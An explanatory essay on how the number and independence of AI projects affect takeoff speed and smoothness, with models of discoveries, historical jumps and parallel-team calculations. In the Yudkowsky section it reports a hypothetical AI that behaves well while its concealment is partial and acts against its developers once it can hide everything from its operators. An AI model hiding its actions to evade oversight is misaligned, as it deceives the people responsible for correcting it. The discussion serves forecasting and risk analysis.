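# How the number and independence of AI projects affect the speed and smoothness of takeoff

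## What is a takeoff, and what counts as a separate AI project?

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. Research matters because a system that can do AI research can help build its own successor. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and forecasts of how long one would take range from days to decades. The forecasts depend partly on who is building AI, because one secretive laboratory and twenty rival companies might spend the same total amount and still reach the same level of ability at different times and by different steps.

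The speed and smoothness of a takeoff are easy to confuse. Speed refers to how much calendar time the takeoff lasts. Smoothness is how closely progress follows its earlier trend, whether that trend is fast or slow. A takeoff is less smooth if it includes a jump, which is a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

The speed of a takeoff is different from its smoothness, as two invented curves show. Suppose 200 points on some scale means "as good at research as a human expert" and 300 means "far beyond any human". On curve A, AI keeps gaining 100 points a year, the same rate as before the takeoff, so the takeoff is smooth and lasts one year. On curve B, AI gains 2 points in most years but 40 in years four and nine because of breakthroughs, so the takeoff lasts twelve years and most of the progress comes in two jumps.

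| | Start | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A (12 months) | 200 | 225 | 250 | 275 | 300 |
| Curve B (12 years) | 200 | 206 | 250 | 294 | 300 |

Curve A is fast and smooth. It would be terrifying to live through, but anyone could have predicted it by extending the earlier trend in a straight line. Curve B is slow and jumpy. People would have years to adjust, except during the two years when that method failed.

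A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues for something close to curve A. Training a large model takes far more chips than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run many copies. The post estimates that OpenAI could run GPT-4, its 2023 model, on about 300,000 tasks at once. If each later generation had ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, the company could run the model two generations later on tens of millions of tasks at once. If that model did research as well as an average OpenAI researcher, these rough figures imply that the company's research workforce would have grown about 100,000-fold. The author's best guess is that AI would then go from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity in under a year, with no break in the trend.

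*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the risks of advanced AI, likewise separates these outcomes and adds another: whether many comparable systems or only a few have the resulting capability. It defines speed as the growth rate of the economy, which differs slightly from calendar time. Its table of published views lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as expecting explosive growth, no sudden jump and many comparable systems, and Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting explosive growth with a jump and very few such systems.

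### Measuring a jump

The usual unit for the size of a jump is years of progress at the earlier rate, and it comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the jump is 100 − 5 = 95 years. Similarly, each breakthrough on curve B delivers 20 years of progress at the old rate in one year, so it is a 19-year jump.

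AI Impacts call a jump equal to 10 to 100 years of earlier progress moderate and anything bigger large. They looked at 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one of 10 years or more in 20 of them. Nuclear weapons made a jump of roughly 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. By contrast, the ratings of the best chess programs show no jump above ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither does AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people remember as a sudden advance. First appearances need separate treatment because, as AI Impacts point out in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, any metric that goes from zero to one has trivially made infinitely many years of progress in a day.

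The measure's weakness is that someone has to decide what the earlier trend was. The steamship Great Eastern was a jump of around 400 years in ship size if the earlier trend is an exponential curve fitted to the Royal Navy's largest ships, but only 11 or 13 years if it is a hyperbolic curve, which steepens more sharply. The choice matters a good deal for takeoff because many people expect AI progress to steepen. An observer who extends a straight line will see jumps throughout a curve that looks smooth to someone who allowed for the steepening.

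A recent AI case shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The frontier is the highest capability any project has reached at a given date, and one way to track it is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research organisation Epoch AI scores language models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and the frontier rose from 130.0 to 136.6 in twelve weeks. Epoch's figure for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year, which would put the frontier a little under eleven months ahead of trend after those twelve weeks. But between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the frontier had been rising by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate it was about two years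 ahead.

Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. A ten-year jump from here would need a gain of 140 points at once, nearly four times the total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the top model of June 2026. Because progress is already this fast, an advance can be alarming and still fall well short of what AI Impacts would call even a moderate jump.

The lead is how much earlier the first project reaches a capability than the second. Leads at the frontier have mostly been short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year, and according to Epoch AI, the next-longest stay was a little over three months.

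### What "independent" can mean

A project is an organisation, or a unit within one, that decides for itself what AI system to build and controls the resources to build it. Strictly, two projects are independent to the degree that we can't predict one's success or failure from the other's. In practice, people also call projects independent in a looser sense when they have separate control, take different technical approaches, or work in isolation, so that neither learns what the other finds out. Each of these makes strict independence more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and two projects can easily have one without the others.

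Z.ai, a Chinese developer, publishes the trained parameters of its GLM models for anyone to download. It is separately controlled, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decides what it builds, but its findings are about as far from isolated as a company's can be. Z.ai is also not a marginal case, because Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

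A company might have one team training ever larger language models and another trying to simulate a brain. Their approaches are very different, but the company's board can close both. Two separate firms might share no information while training the same kind of network on much the same text. They are separately controlled and isolated from each other, but if that kind of network stops improving, both get stuck in the same year. The second case is more likely to mislead predictions about smoothness, because the firms look like two attempts but may behave more like one.

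### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72, in 37 countries.

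That apparent rapid growth is almost entirely the result of a more thorough search. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues added a database of start-ups, a code-hosting site and tips from readers of the first survey. When they recounted 2017 using the additional sources, they found 70 projects. By the second survey, 13 of those had dropped out and 15 new ones had appeared, a net increase of two.

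The survey counted a project as active if it had any visible update in the previous three years, even one that reported no progress on AGI. The project also had to say it was building AGI, or be doing research towards something people consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Projects that claimed the goal but showed no other sign of working on it went into a separate list. The survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they stated AGI as their aim, because there was too much deep learning to cover project by project and the authors expected it to overwhelm the rest of the survey.

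This rule was sensible for a census of declared intentions, but the list of 72 projects is little help in predicting who would reach the frontier. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and "small" meant about five full-time people or fewer. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic brain projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. It can also be hard to tell whether projects are separately controlled. The list counts OpenCog and SingularityNET as two projects, though Ben Goertzel led both.

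### Counting developers in late 2026

Counting developers by capability gives much smaller numbers, which depend on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. Epoch AI's scores for models released up to 2 August 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, at 162.5. At 14 points a year, each point below that represents a lag of a little under a month. OpenAI is within three months of the top, and Moonshot and Alibaba, both Chinese, are within six. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are within eight months, and Z.ai and Thinking Machines are within a year.

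These scores have margins of error of two or three points either way, so the order in the middle means little. A different index, Artificial Analysis (2026), also had Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places on 4 September, with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra included. It ordered the middle differently, with Meta next, followed by SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google.

Computing power is another way to compare AI projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. DeepMind's figure could be as low as 1.0 million or as high as 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips.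 The ranking may have changed since then, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

These five are all American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the list covers the largest US developers for now, and that developers with fewer resources, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, can also be at the frontier. The capability scores support this, since Moonshot and Alibaba rank third and fourth without being among the five biggest users of chips.

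Using chips is also different from owning them. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Only Google and Meta are on both lists. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, and Google is also one of its closest competitors. SpaceX likewise rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while running its own AI developer. These are separate projects by any ordinary standard, but those that rent compute control it only for as long as their contracts last.

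| Criterion | Date | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with an AGI aim | 2020 | 72 |
| Top score on Epoch's index at any time since March 2023 | August 2026 | 3 |
| Within 3 months of the top score | August 2026 | 2 |
| Within 6 months | August 2026 | 4 |
| Within 8 months | August 2026 | 8 |
| Within 12 months | August 2026 | 10 |
| Use of more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, among those Epoch covers | December 2025 | 5 |

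For questions about the frontier, the relevant number of projects is roughly two to ten, not 72. Whether the low or high end is right depends on the question. A project seven months behind hardly affects who is ahead this week, but it matters a lot if the leader stalls for a year.

### What the number of projects could change

The number of projects could affect how smoothly the frontier advances, how long the leader's lead is, and how fast the whole field progresses. These three need not change together, but people who say that more projects would make takeoff "slower" or "safer" often mean only one of them.

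If a government splits one large AI lab into five, each with a fifth of the staff and chips, progress at the frontier may well become smoother, because any of the five can advance it. The leading project's lead probably shrinks. But the field could advance more slowly, because the five labs repeat one another's experiments and none has the resources for the largest training runs. If four new companies with new funding join the original lab instead, the effects on smoothness and the lead may be similar while the field advances faster.

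Progress can also be smooth while one project pulls further ahead. Suppose two projects start level, and one steadily gains 20 points a year while the other gains 10. The frontier rises in a straight line, with no jumps. After five years the leader is 100 points above the start, a level the follower will need another five years to reach, and the lead is still growing. Accelerating progress, on the other hand, need not produce a leader. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that even an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research over a long stretch, could lift all projects at the same rate and leave nobody ahead.

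## Why would more projects make progress smoother?

Paul Christiano expects that when something is obviously valuable, many people will usually work on it and try several approaches at once. He also holds that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. Advanced AI is obviously valuable, so he expects its frontier to advance gradually too, unless somebody can show why it should be an exception. He accepts that nuclear weapons broke the pattern, but there were excellent reasons to expect that they would, and he hasn't seen equally good ones for AI.

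Crowding has this effect partly because people take the large, easy gains early. For example, a computer that sorts a million items by comparing each one with every other needs about half a trillion comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, needs about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparisons can do much better, so nobody will repeat that gain. Because almost everyone who uses computers needs sorting, people found the big improvement at the start and have been refining it since. Leaps of that size are more likely on obscure problems that few people have tried to solve.

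Christiano also argues that a worse version usually comes before a good one. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he expects a slightly worse AI to precede an incredibly intelligent one and to have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. He thinks new approaches also usually start out worse than old ones, and that in big fields people invest in them well before they catch up. Suppose an old method scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while a new one scores 20 and gains 25. The new method catches up after four years, when both score 120. From then on the best available score rises by 25 points a year instead of 5, but it never jumps, and anyone who had plotted both methods' scores could have predicted when the change would happen.

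A new approach can still look sudden to outsiders if a private project puts 20 person-years of work into it before announcing anything, even though the project's staff saw steady gains. Christiano thinks this matters less as a field grows, because 20 person-years becomes a smaller share of the field's total work.

In his best-known forecast, Christiano expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), world output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this "slow" version would be a drastic change. Alexander says Christiano gives the faster version about a one in three chance.

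This reasoning is about the amount of effort in a field, which isn't quite the same as the number of projects. A thousand researchers in one company make a field about as crowded as a thousand spread across ten. On Christiano's argument, more projects make progress smoother if they bring in new people and money or try things that a single management would have ruled out.

### The averaging model

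A small model gives the argument some numbers. Suppose a field makes n discoveries a year on average, each one raises the frontier by the same amount, and they arrive independently of one another. Some years will bring more than n and some fewer. For independent arrivals, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical year is from the average) is √n, so as a share of average progress the yearly fluctuation is

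√n / n = 1/√n

If a field averages four discoveries a year, the fluctuation is 50%. It will make no progress in about one year in 55, and at least double its usual progress in about one year in 20. With an average of 100 discoveries a year, the fluctuation is 10%, and about two years in three will bring between 90 and 110 discoveries.

Suppose each project makes four discoveries a year, publishes them all, and never duplicates another project's work. One project gives n = 4 and 25 projects give n = 100, so with 25 projects the field moves 25 times as fast but is only five times as steady. The first few extra projects smooth progress the most. Going from one project to four cuts the fluctuation from 50% to 25%, but halving it again takes a total of 16 projects, and halving it once more takes 64.

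Progress in a field like this varies from year to year but doesn't jump. A ten-year jump would take 44 discoveries in a year when four are expected, and there is almost no chance of that. Large jumps must come from discoveries of unequal size, or from one of the model's other assumptions being wrong.

The most important assumption is that projects share their findings. Suppose the 25 projects keep everything secret. The frontier is then whatever the best single project has achieved, typically about eight discoveries after one year. Projects that shared everything would have 100 between them. Now suppose one project makes a discovery as large as 40 ordinary ones. That equals less than five months of progress for projects that share, but ten years of progress for a project on its own. If a secretive project that is already in the lead makes the discovery, the frontier jumps by about that much.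 Close rivals still make progress a little smoother, because one of them can take over when the leader stalls, but they don't make the leader's breakthroughs smaller.

The discoveries also have to be independent. If every project is waiting for the same new chips, their good and bad years will coincide, and adding projects won't make overall progress smoother.

The model also works only if ideas don't run out. If 25 projects search among the same few ideas, they'll find the same ones many times over, and each idea counts only once toward n. As Christiano points out, using up ideas can make progress smoother if the large ones are found first. But if a field runs short of ideas of every size, so that n falls from 100 to 25, the yearly fluctuation doubles from 10% to 20%.

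Finally, each discovery has to improve performance as soon as someone makes it. Suppose a machine needs ten parts and does nothing useful with nine. If engineers perfect one part a year, their knowledge grows evenly, but the machine's performance stays at zero for nine years and then jumps.

### When a few discoveries dominate

Progress can still be smooth when discoveries vary somewhat in size. If the standard deviation of discovery sizes is twice their mean, the fluctuation at n = 100 is 22% instead of 10%, and it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But if the largest discoveries are big enough, averaging barely smooths progress.

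A standard example is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, where the chance that a discovery is more than x times the minimum size is 1/x^1.5. One discovery in eight is more than 4 times the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than 100 times. The mean is 3 times the minimum, but the variance is infinite, so the 1/√n rule no longer holds.

To see how large the biggest of n discoveries will be, look for the size that only about one of them exceeds:

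n / x^1.5 = 1, so x = n^(2/3)

The total size of n discoveries grows in proportion to n, while the size of the largest grows as n^(2/3), so the largest discovery's share of the total falls only as n^(−1/3). Halving that share takes eight times as many discoveries, compared with twice as many if all discoveries were the same size.

| Discoveries a year | Yearly fluctuation, equal sizes | Largest discovery as a share of an average year's progress, equal sizes | The same share, Pareto (typical year) | Average wait for one discovery worth ten years' progress, Pareto |
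|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 28% | 330 years |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 9% | 1,600 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 2% | 16,000 years |

Crowding still helps here, but much less. With 25 times as many discoveries a year, ten-year jumps become five times rarer. If the exponent were 1.2, which puts even more of the total into a few very large discoveries, the same increase would make ten-year jumps only about twice as rare. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the largest discovery's share of the total doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of discoveries grows.

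These exponents are only illustrations. A short record is little help in choosing the right one for AI, because the events that would show which is right are rare. For decades, a field with an exponent of 1.5 could look much like one in which sizes hardly vary.

### Lumpiness and effort

In this model, a field can be described by the lumpiness of its available discoveries, meaning how much of total progress comes from a few large ones, and by the total effort people put into finding them. More effort makes progress smoother if lumpiness stays the same, so a world with a trillion people would probably have smoother AI progress than ours. Whether our actual effort is enough to make progress smooth is an empirical question, and even tens of trillions of dollars in spending might fall short if the discoveries are lumpy enough.

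Someone can accept everything Christiano says about crowding and still expect a jump if they think intelligence depends on a few large discoveries. The best reply is that large ideas rarely work straight away. A new way of training models needs suitable data, changes to the software that spreads the work across thousands of chips, and a lot of trial and error with settings. One large idea then turns into hundreds of smaller pieces of work, some of which go better than expected and some worse.

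There are other explanations of why progress is so often smooth, and the number of projects matters more in some than in others.

One reason progress can be smooth is that most technologies have many parts. Engineers can work on an aircraft's engines, wings and software at the same time, so slow progress on one part rarely stops the whole aircraft from improving. But a single large company can employ all of those engineers, so this kind of smoothing doesn't require rivals. It may also be weaker in AI, where models have a fairly simple and uniform design and most of the parts are in the chips and software used for training.

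Another explanation for smooth progress is that it depends on what researchers know, and people learn at a fairly steady rate. If so, the number of projects hardly matters, though sharing knowledge between them does.

A third possibility is that progress comes from many discoveries, most of them small. This is the averaging model, and it's the only one of the three in which extra projects smooth progress directly. Chip-making may combine many small discoveries with larger ideas. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the long and regular shrinking of transistors, as a series of S-curves in which each new technique works over a range of sizes, reaches its limit, and is replaced by another. If that's right, a field can depend on big new ideas for decades and still stay close to its trend.

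Causation might also run the other way, with smooth progress drawing more people into a field. A field with many small, profitable improvements gives work to a lot of people, who don't have to be exceptional to contribute, while a field with only a few enormous improvements employs very few. If so, the large number of people now working on AI is good evidence that AI currently offers many small improvements, but much weaker evidence about whether a large one lies ahead.

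A smooth forecast can hide sudden jumps in progress. Suppose a breakthrough worth 10 points is certain to arrive within ten years and is equally likely to arrive in each of them. Expected progress is then one point a year, but in every possible future all 10 points arrive in a single year and the other nine years bring no progress.

### What history says about jumps

AI Impacts put together the largest collection of relevant cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for the 37 trends AI Impacts had studied by then. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate all at once, and another five produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. A further 48 events departed from some trend less clearly.

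Those totals need careful interpretation because AI Impacts was searching for jumps. Discover reported that the project would pay between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example. At that point, the project had two large examples, nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors that appeared from 1986.

Choosing cases this way should make jumps look more common than they are. Even so, roughly half of the trends had no jump of ten years or more, which suggests that the rate among ordinary trends is low. AI Impacts calls the base rate for large jumps "extremely low". But because people compiled the list by looking for jumps, the study is a poor test of whether crowding is the reason they are rare. A better test would be to choose crowded and neglected fields without knowing their history and count the jumps in each. Some of the individual cases are still informative, though.

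The most striking example is sending a short message across the Atlantic. AI Impacts found a jump of 1,465 years from Columbus's second voyage in 1493, one of 2,085 years from the first telegraph cable in 1858, and one of 1,335 years from the second cable in 1866. The 1858 cable took hours to carry a short greeting from Queen Victoria and failed within weeks. So a worse version did come before the good one, as Christiano would expect, but it was itself an enormous jump, because even a slow telegraph is much faster than a steamship.

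The Atlantic Telegraph Company was the only serious project behind the 1858 attempt to lay a transatlantic cable, so the case is at least compatible with the idea that jumps happen where few people are working. The case would be harder for Christiano to explain if a dozen companies had been laying rival cables.

These jumps are also large partly because they are measured in years of earlier progress, and ships had been getting faster very slowly. When progress is slow, even a modest improvement amounts to centuries of it. A crowded field usually moves faster, so the same improvement would amount to fewer years there, even if crowding had no effect on the discoveries themselves. Some of the apparent smoothness of crowded fields therefore comes from the unit of measurement. The smoothness may still matter, since people used to fast progress may be better prepared for a given gain, but an improvement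 that amounts to only two years of AI progress could be very large.

Warships are harder to interpret. According to AI Impacts, the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years on one measure of size and six on another between 1637 and 1876. A single buyer ordered all of these ships, so one would expect irregular steps. But if the earlier trend is treated as a hyperbolic curve, neither measure shows a jump of more than ten years. Transatlantic passenger travel fits the crowded-field argument less well. AI Impacts found at least seven jumps of more than ten years, including two of more than a hundred, in a market where shipping lines and airlines came to compete. Whether this counts against Christiano depends on how many competitors there were at the time of each jump.

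A large discovery can fail to produce a visible jump in a broad measure. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015. Deaths also depend on how many people catch the disease and how many are diagnosed in time. World output is an even broader measure, so a prediction that it will grow smoothly is easier to meet. Even so, its growth hasn't been perfectly smooth. In one long series of estimates, there are two cases around the time of the agricultural revolution when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long.

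AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the chess and image-recognition trends, which fits Christiano's view better. The record is good evidence that large jumps are rare, but only suggestive evidence that having more projects in a field makes them rarer.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that we can learn much about AI from any such record. He mainly objects to inferring gradual effects from gradual technology. In the exchange with Christiano, he accepts that every powerful AI will have had precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the ideas must have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but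 these weren't just slightly slower versions of it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contained little that was new to AI research, but Yudkowsky says it still broke the trend in Go performance.

In terms of the averaging model, he disputes the assumption that each discovery counts as soon as someone makes it. He also gives hypothetical AI examples. An AI that can hide 95% of what it's doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that can hide everything has no such reason. A small difference in ability could therefore completely change how an AI behaves.

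Yudkowsky's most controversial example is evolution. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they haven't developed even a tenth of the technology needed to reach the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along and won't overlook a simple, hugely valuable improvement. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, which couldn't have happened if the company had been paying attention to profit. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change to a brain still produced competence across a vast range of new tasks, so such changes must exist. Alexander ended up giving the comparison little weight.

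AI Impacts consider a more general form of this worry, that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm that somebody will find in a single step. They point out that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Before changing their minds, they would want a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. They also doubt that the ease of copying software makes much difference on its own. Anyone can install a new audio player on millions of machines in a day, but it replaces one only slightly worse.

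That reply relies on the slightly worse version being nearly as useful, which Yudkowsky disputes. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky's preferred precedents are Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano's are chess programs, computers and ships. Ships could support either side, because the number of jumps depends so much on the choice of curve.

Yudkowsky also objects that no earlier technology could improve itself. People have never had a copy of their own source code to experiment on. Every trend that AI Impacts measured came from researchers who thought at human speed. Alexander illustrates the problem with an old argument of Yudkowsky's about computer chips. If human engineers take a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip, then by simple division, engineers who think a million times faster should take 47 seconds, though factories and materials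 would slow them down long before they reached that speed.

This second objection is more about speed than smoothness. In the averaging model, faster researchers make more discoveries a year, so progress gets both faster and steadier. Progress would follow a very steep curve without jumps. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks world output may keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, partly because regulators and habit will keep earlier systems from transforming the economy. He therefore expects no four-year doubling of output beforehand, so Christiano's forecast could fail even if AI capabilities never jump unexpectedly.

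Having more projects offers little protection against the kind of threshold Yudkowsky describes. If an AI will not act against its developers until it can hide all of its actions, the first system able to do so would still behave differently from all the others, even if a hundred projects published everything and the frontier of capabilities advanced at an almost perfectly steady pace.

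## How can one estimate how many parallel teams are needed?

The number of teams needed depends on the goal, and can be three or several thousand even in the same field. If the goal is for AI to reach some ability by a certain date, there must be enough teams for at least one to succeed. If the goal is to prevent a single project from getting far ahead of the rest, there must be enough for a second team to be close behind the first. A funder may care only about the quality of the best result.

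The calculations below assume that teams are independent in the strict sense and that a new team takes no staff or chips from the others. Real AI projects break both assumptions, so these counts are only a starting point.

### The chance that at least one team succeeds

Suppose each team has the same probability p of succeeding. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent teams all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability P that at least one succeeds is therefore

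P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

which rearranges to

N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

If each team has a 5% chance and the target is 90%, N is 2.303/0.0513, or 44.9, so the field needs 45 teams.

| Each team's chance | Teams for a 50% chance of a success | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Raising the target from 90% to 99% always takes about twice as many teams. Estimating p, each team's chance of success, is harder. When p is small, the number of teams needed, N, is close to 2.3/p for a 90% target, so an error in p changes N by about the same factor. The field needs 230 teams if p is 1% but only 45 if p is 5%, and that much uncertainty about p is normal for a technology nobody has built yet.

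If the aim is to avoid a monopoly, at least two teams have to succeed. At p = 5%, 77 teams are needed for a 90% chance of that.

The formula does not hold if the teams can all fail for the same reason. Suppose they all use one approach, which has only a 60% chance of being workable. Each team still has a 5% chance of success overall, which means 8.3% if the approach is workable and zero if it isn't. The 45 teams then have a 59% chance of at least one success, and 450 teams have 60%, which is the limit for any number of teams using that approach. Starting work on a second, unrelated approach with the same odds of being workable would raise the limit to 84%.

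The teams don't all have to start at once unless time is short. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives an example with p = 5% and a target of 95%, for which the formula requires 59 teams. If there is time for six rounds of work, the cheapest plan is to start 6 projects in the first round, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. This plan uses at most 60 projects, but the average is only about 23 because the work often ends early.

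### How far ahead the first team finishes

One can also estimate how many teams are needed to keep the first team's lead short. In the simplest model, every team has the same chance of success each month, however long it has been trying, so arrival times follow an exponential distribution. Suppose a team working alone takes five years on average. With N teams, successes come N times as often, so the average wait for the first is 5/N years. The other N − 1 teams are no closer to success than when they started, so the first team's lead, which is the wait for the second success, averages 5/(N − 1) years.

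For an average lead of three months,

5/(N − 1) = 1/4, so N = 21

The actual lead can differ a lot from the average. With 21 teams, there is still about a 14% chance that the lead will be longer than six months. Being 90% sure of a lead under three months would take 48 teams.

In this model, a team on its own would on average take five years to succeed, but with 21 teams the first success would come on average less than three months after they all start. That might be realistic for chemists testing compounds at random, since any test could succeed, but it's a poor description of an AI project that must first build data centres and train several generations of models.

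One can instead assume that each project runs early or late relative to a planned finishing date, and that the finishing dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year. This gives very different results.

| Teams | Average lead, exponential (mean five years) | Average lead, normal (standard deviation one year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 1.13 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 0.85 years |
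| 5 | 1.25 years | 0.67 years |
| 10 | 0.56 years | 0.54 years |
| 21 | 0.25 years | 0.46 years |
| 100 | 18 days | 0.36 years |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 0.29 years |

With ten teams, the two models give almost the same average lead. But reducing the average lead to three months takes 21 teams under the exponential model and several thousand under the normal model.

This is because only the earliest finishers affect the lead, so the result depends on the early tail of the distribution. In the exponential model, no team can finish before the start date, and finishing soon after it is more likely than finishing in any later period of the same length. Additional teams therefore lead to more finishes close to the start date, and the gap between the first two shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1). The normal distribution has no earliest possible date, and its early tail gets thin very quickly. Most additional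 teams finish near the average date, too late to affect the lead. Occasionally one finishes much earlier, and it may either come second and shorten the leader's lead or come first and set a new one. With 1,000 teams, the first finishes about 3.2 years before the average date and the second about 2.95 years before it.

For some distributions of finishing times, adding teams doesn't shorten the leader's expected lead. Suppose that for every three months earlier one looks, half as many teams have finished. The first team's average lead over the second is then about 4.3 months, whether there are 20 teams or 20,000. If the early tail thins out more slowly than exponentially, adding teams lengthens the expected lead, because each one might finish far ahead of the rest.

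As with the sizes of discoveries, past data can't settle which tail is right, because the cases that would distinguish them are rare. Any claim that a certain number of AI companies guarantees a close race therefore depends mostly on an assumption about the tail's shape, which nobody has measured.

### The best of N attempts

In some fields every team produces something, and the quality of the best result is what matters. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The average for the best of N attempts cannot exceed √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so even the best of a million attempts would average less than 5.3.

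Suppose each team tries a new training method, and these methods add 10 points to a model's score on average, with a standard deviation of 4. With ten teams, the best method should add about 16 points. With 100 teams it should add about 20, and with 1,000 teams about 23. If the teams take bigger risks, so that the standard deviation doubles to 8 but the average stays at 10, the best method from ten teams should add about 22 points. Doubling the standard deviation therefore helps ten teams nearly as much as having a hundred times as many teams would.

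Extra attempts help far more when results are very unequal. In the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 that modelled a few dominant discoveries, ten times as many attempts make the largest discovery about 4.6 times as big. Profits from innovation are very unequal. According to Scherer, studies have found that the most profitable tenth of innovations earn between 48% and 93% of total profits.

Scherer simulated such cases as darts thrown at a board with 100 payoffs, a few of them enormous. A second hit on the same payoff earned nothing. The average payoff was $7,032, and he varied the cost of a throw. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, it was best to throw at least 100 darts, the most he tried, even though about 36 of the 100 landed on payoffs already taken. When costs were high enough that the average throw roughly broke even, the best number was between 15 and 40. So a good deal of duplicated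 work can be worthwhile if each attempt costs little compared with what it might earn.

### When another attempt is worth its cost

Economists have studied parallel development since the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many prototypes of a weapon to pay for. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out an example in 1961 that Scherer retells. In it, a prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise it's a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds N prototypes at once and then develops only one of them, choosing a good design if there is one.

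All N designs are poor with probability 0.6^N, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10N + 50 + 50 × 0.6^N, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6^N.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
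| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

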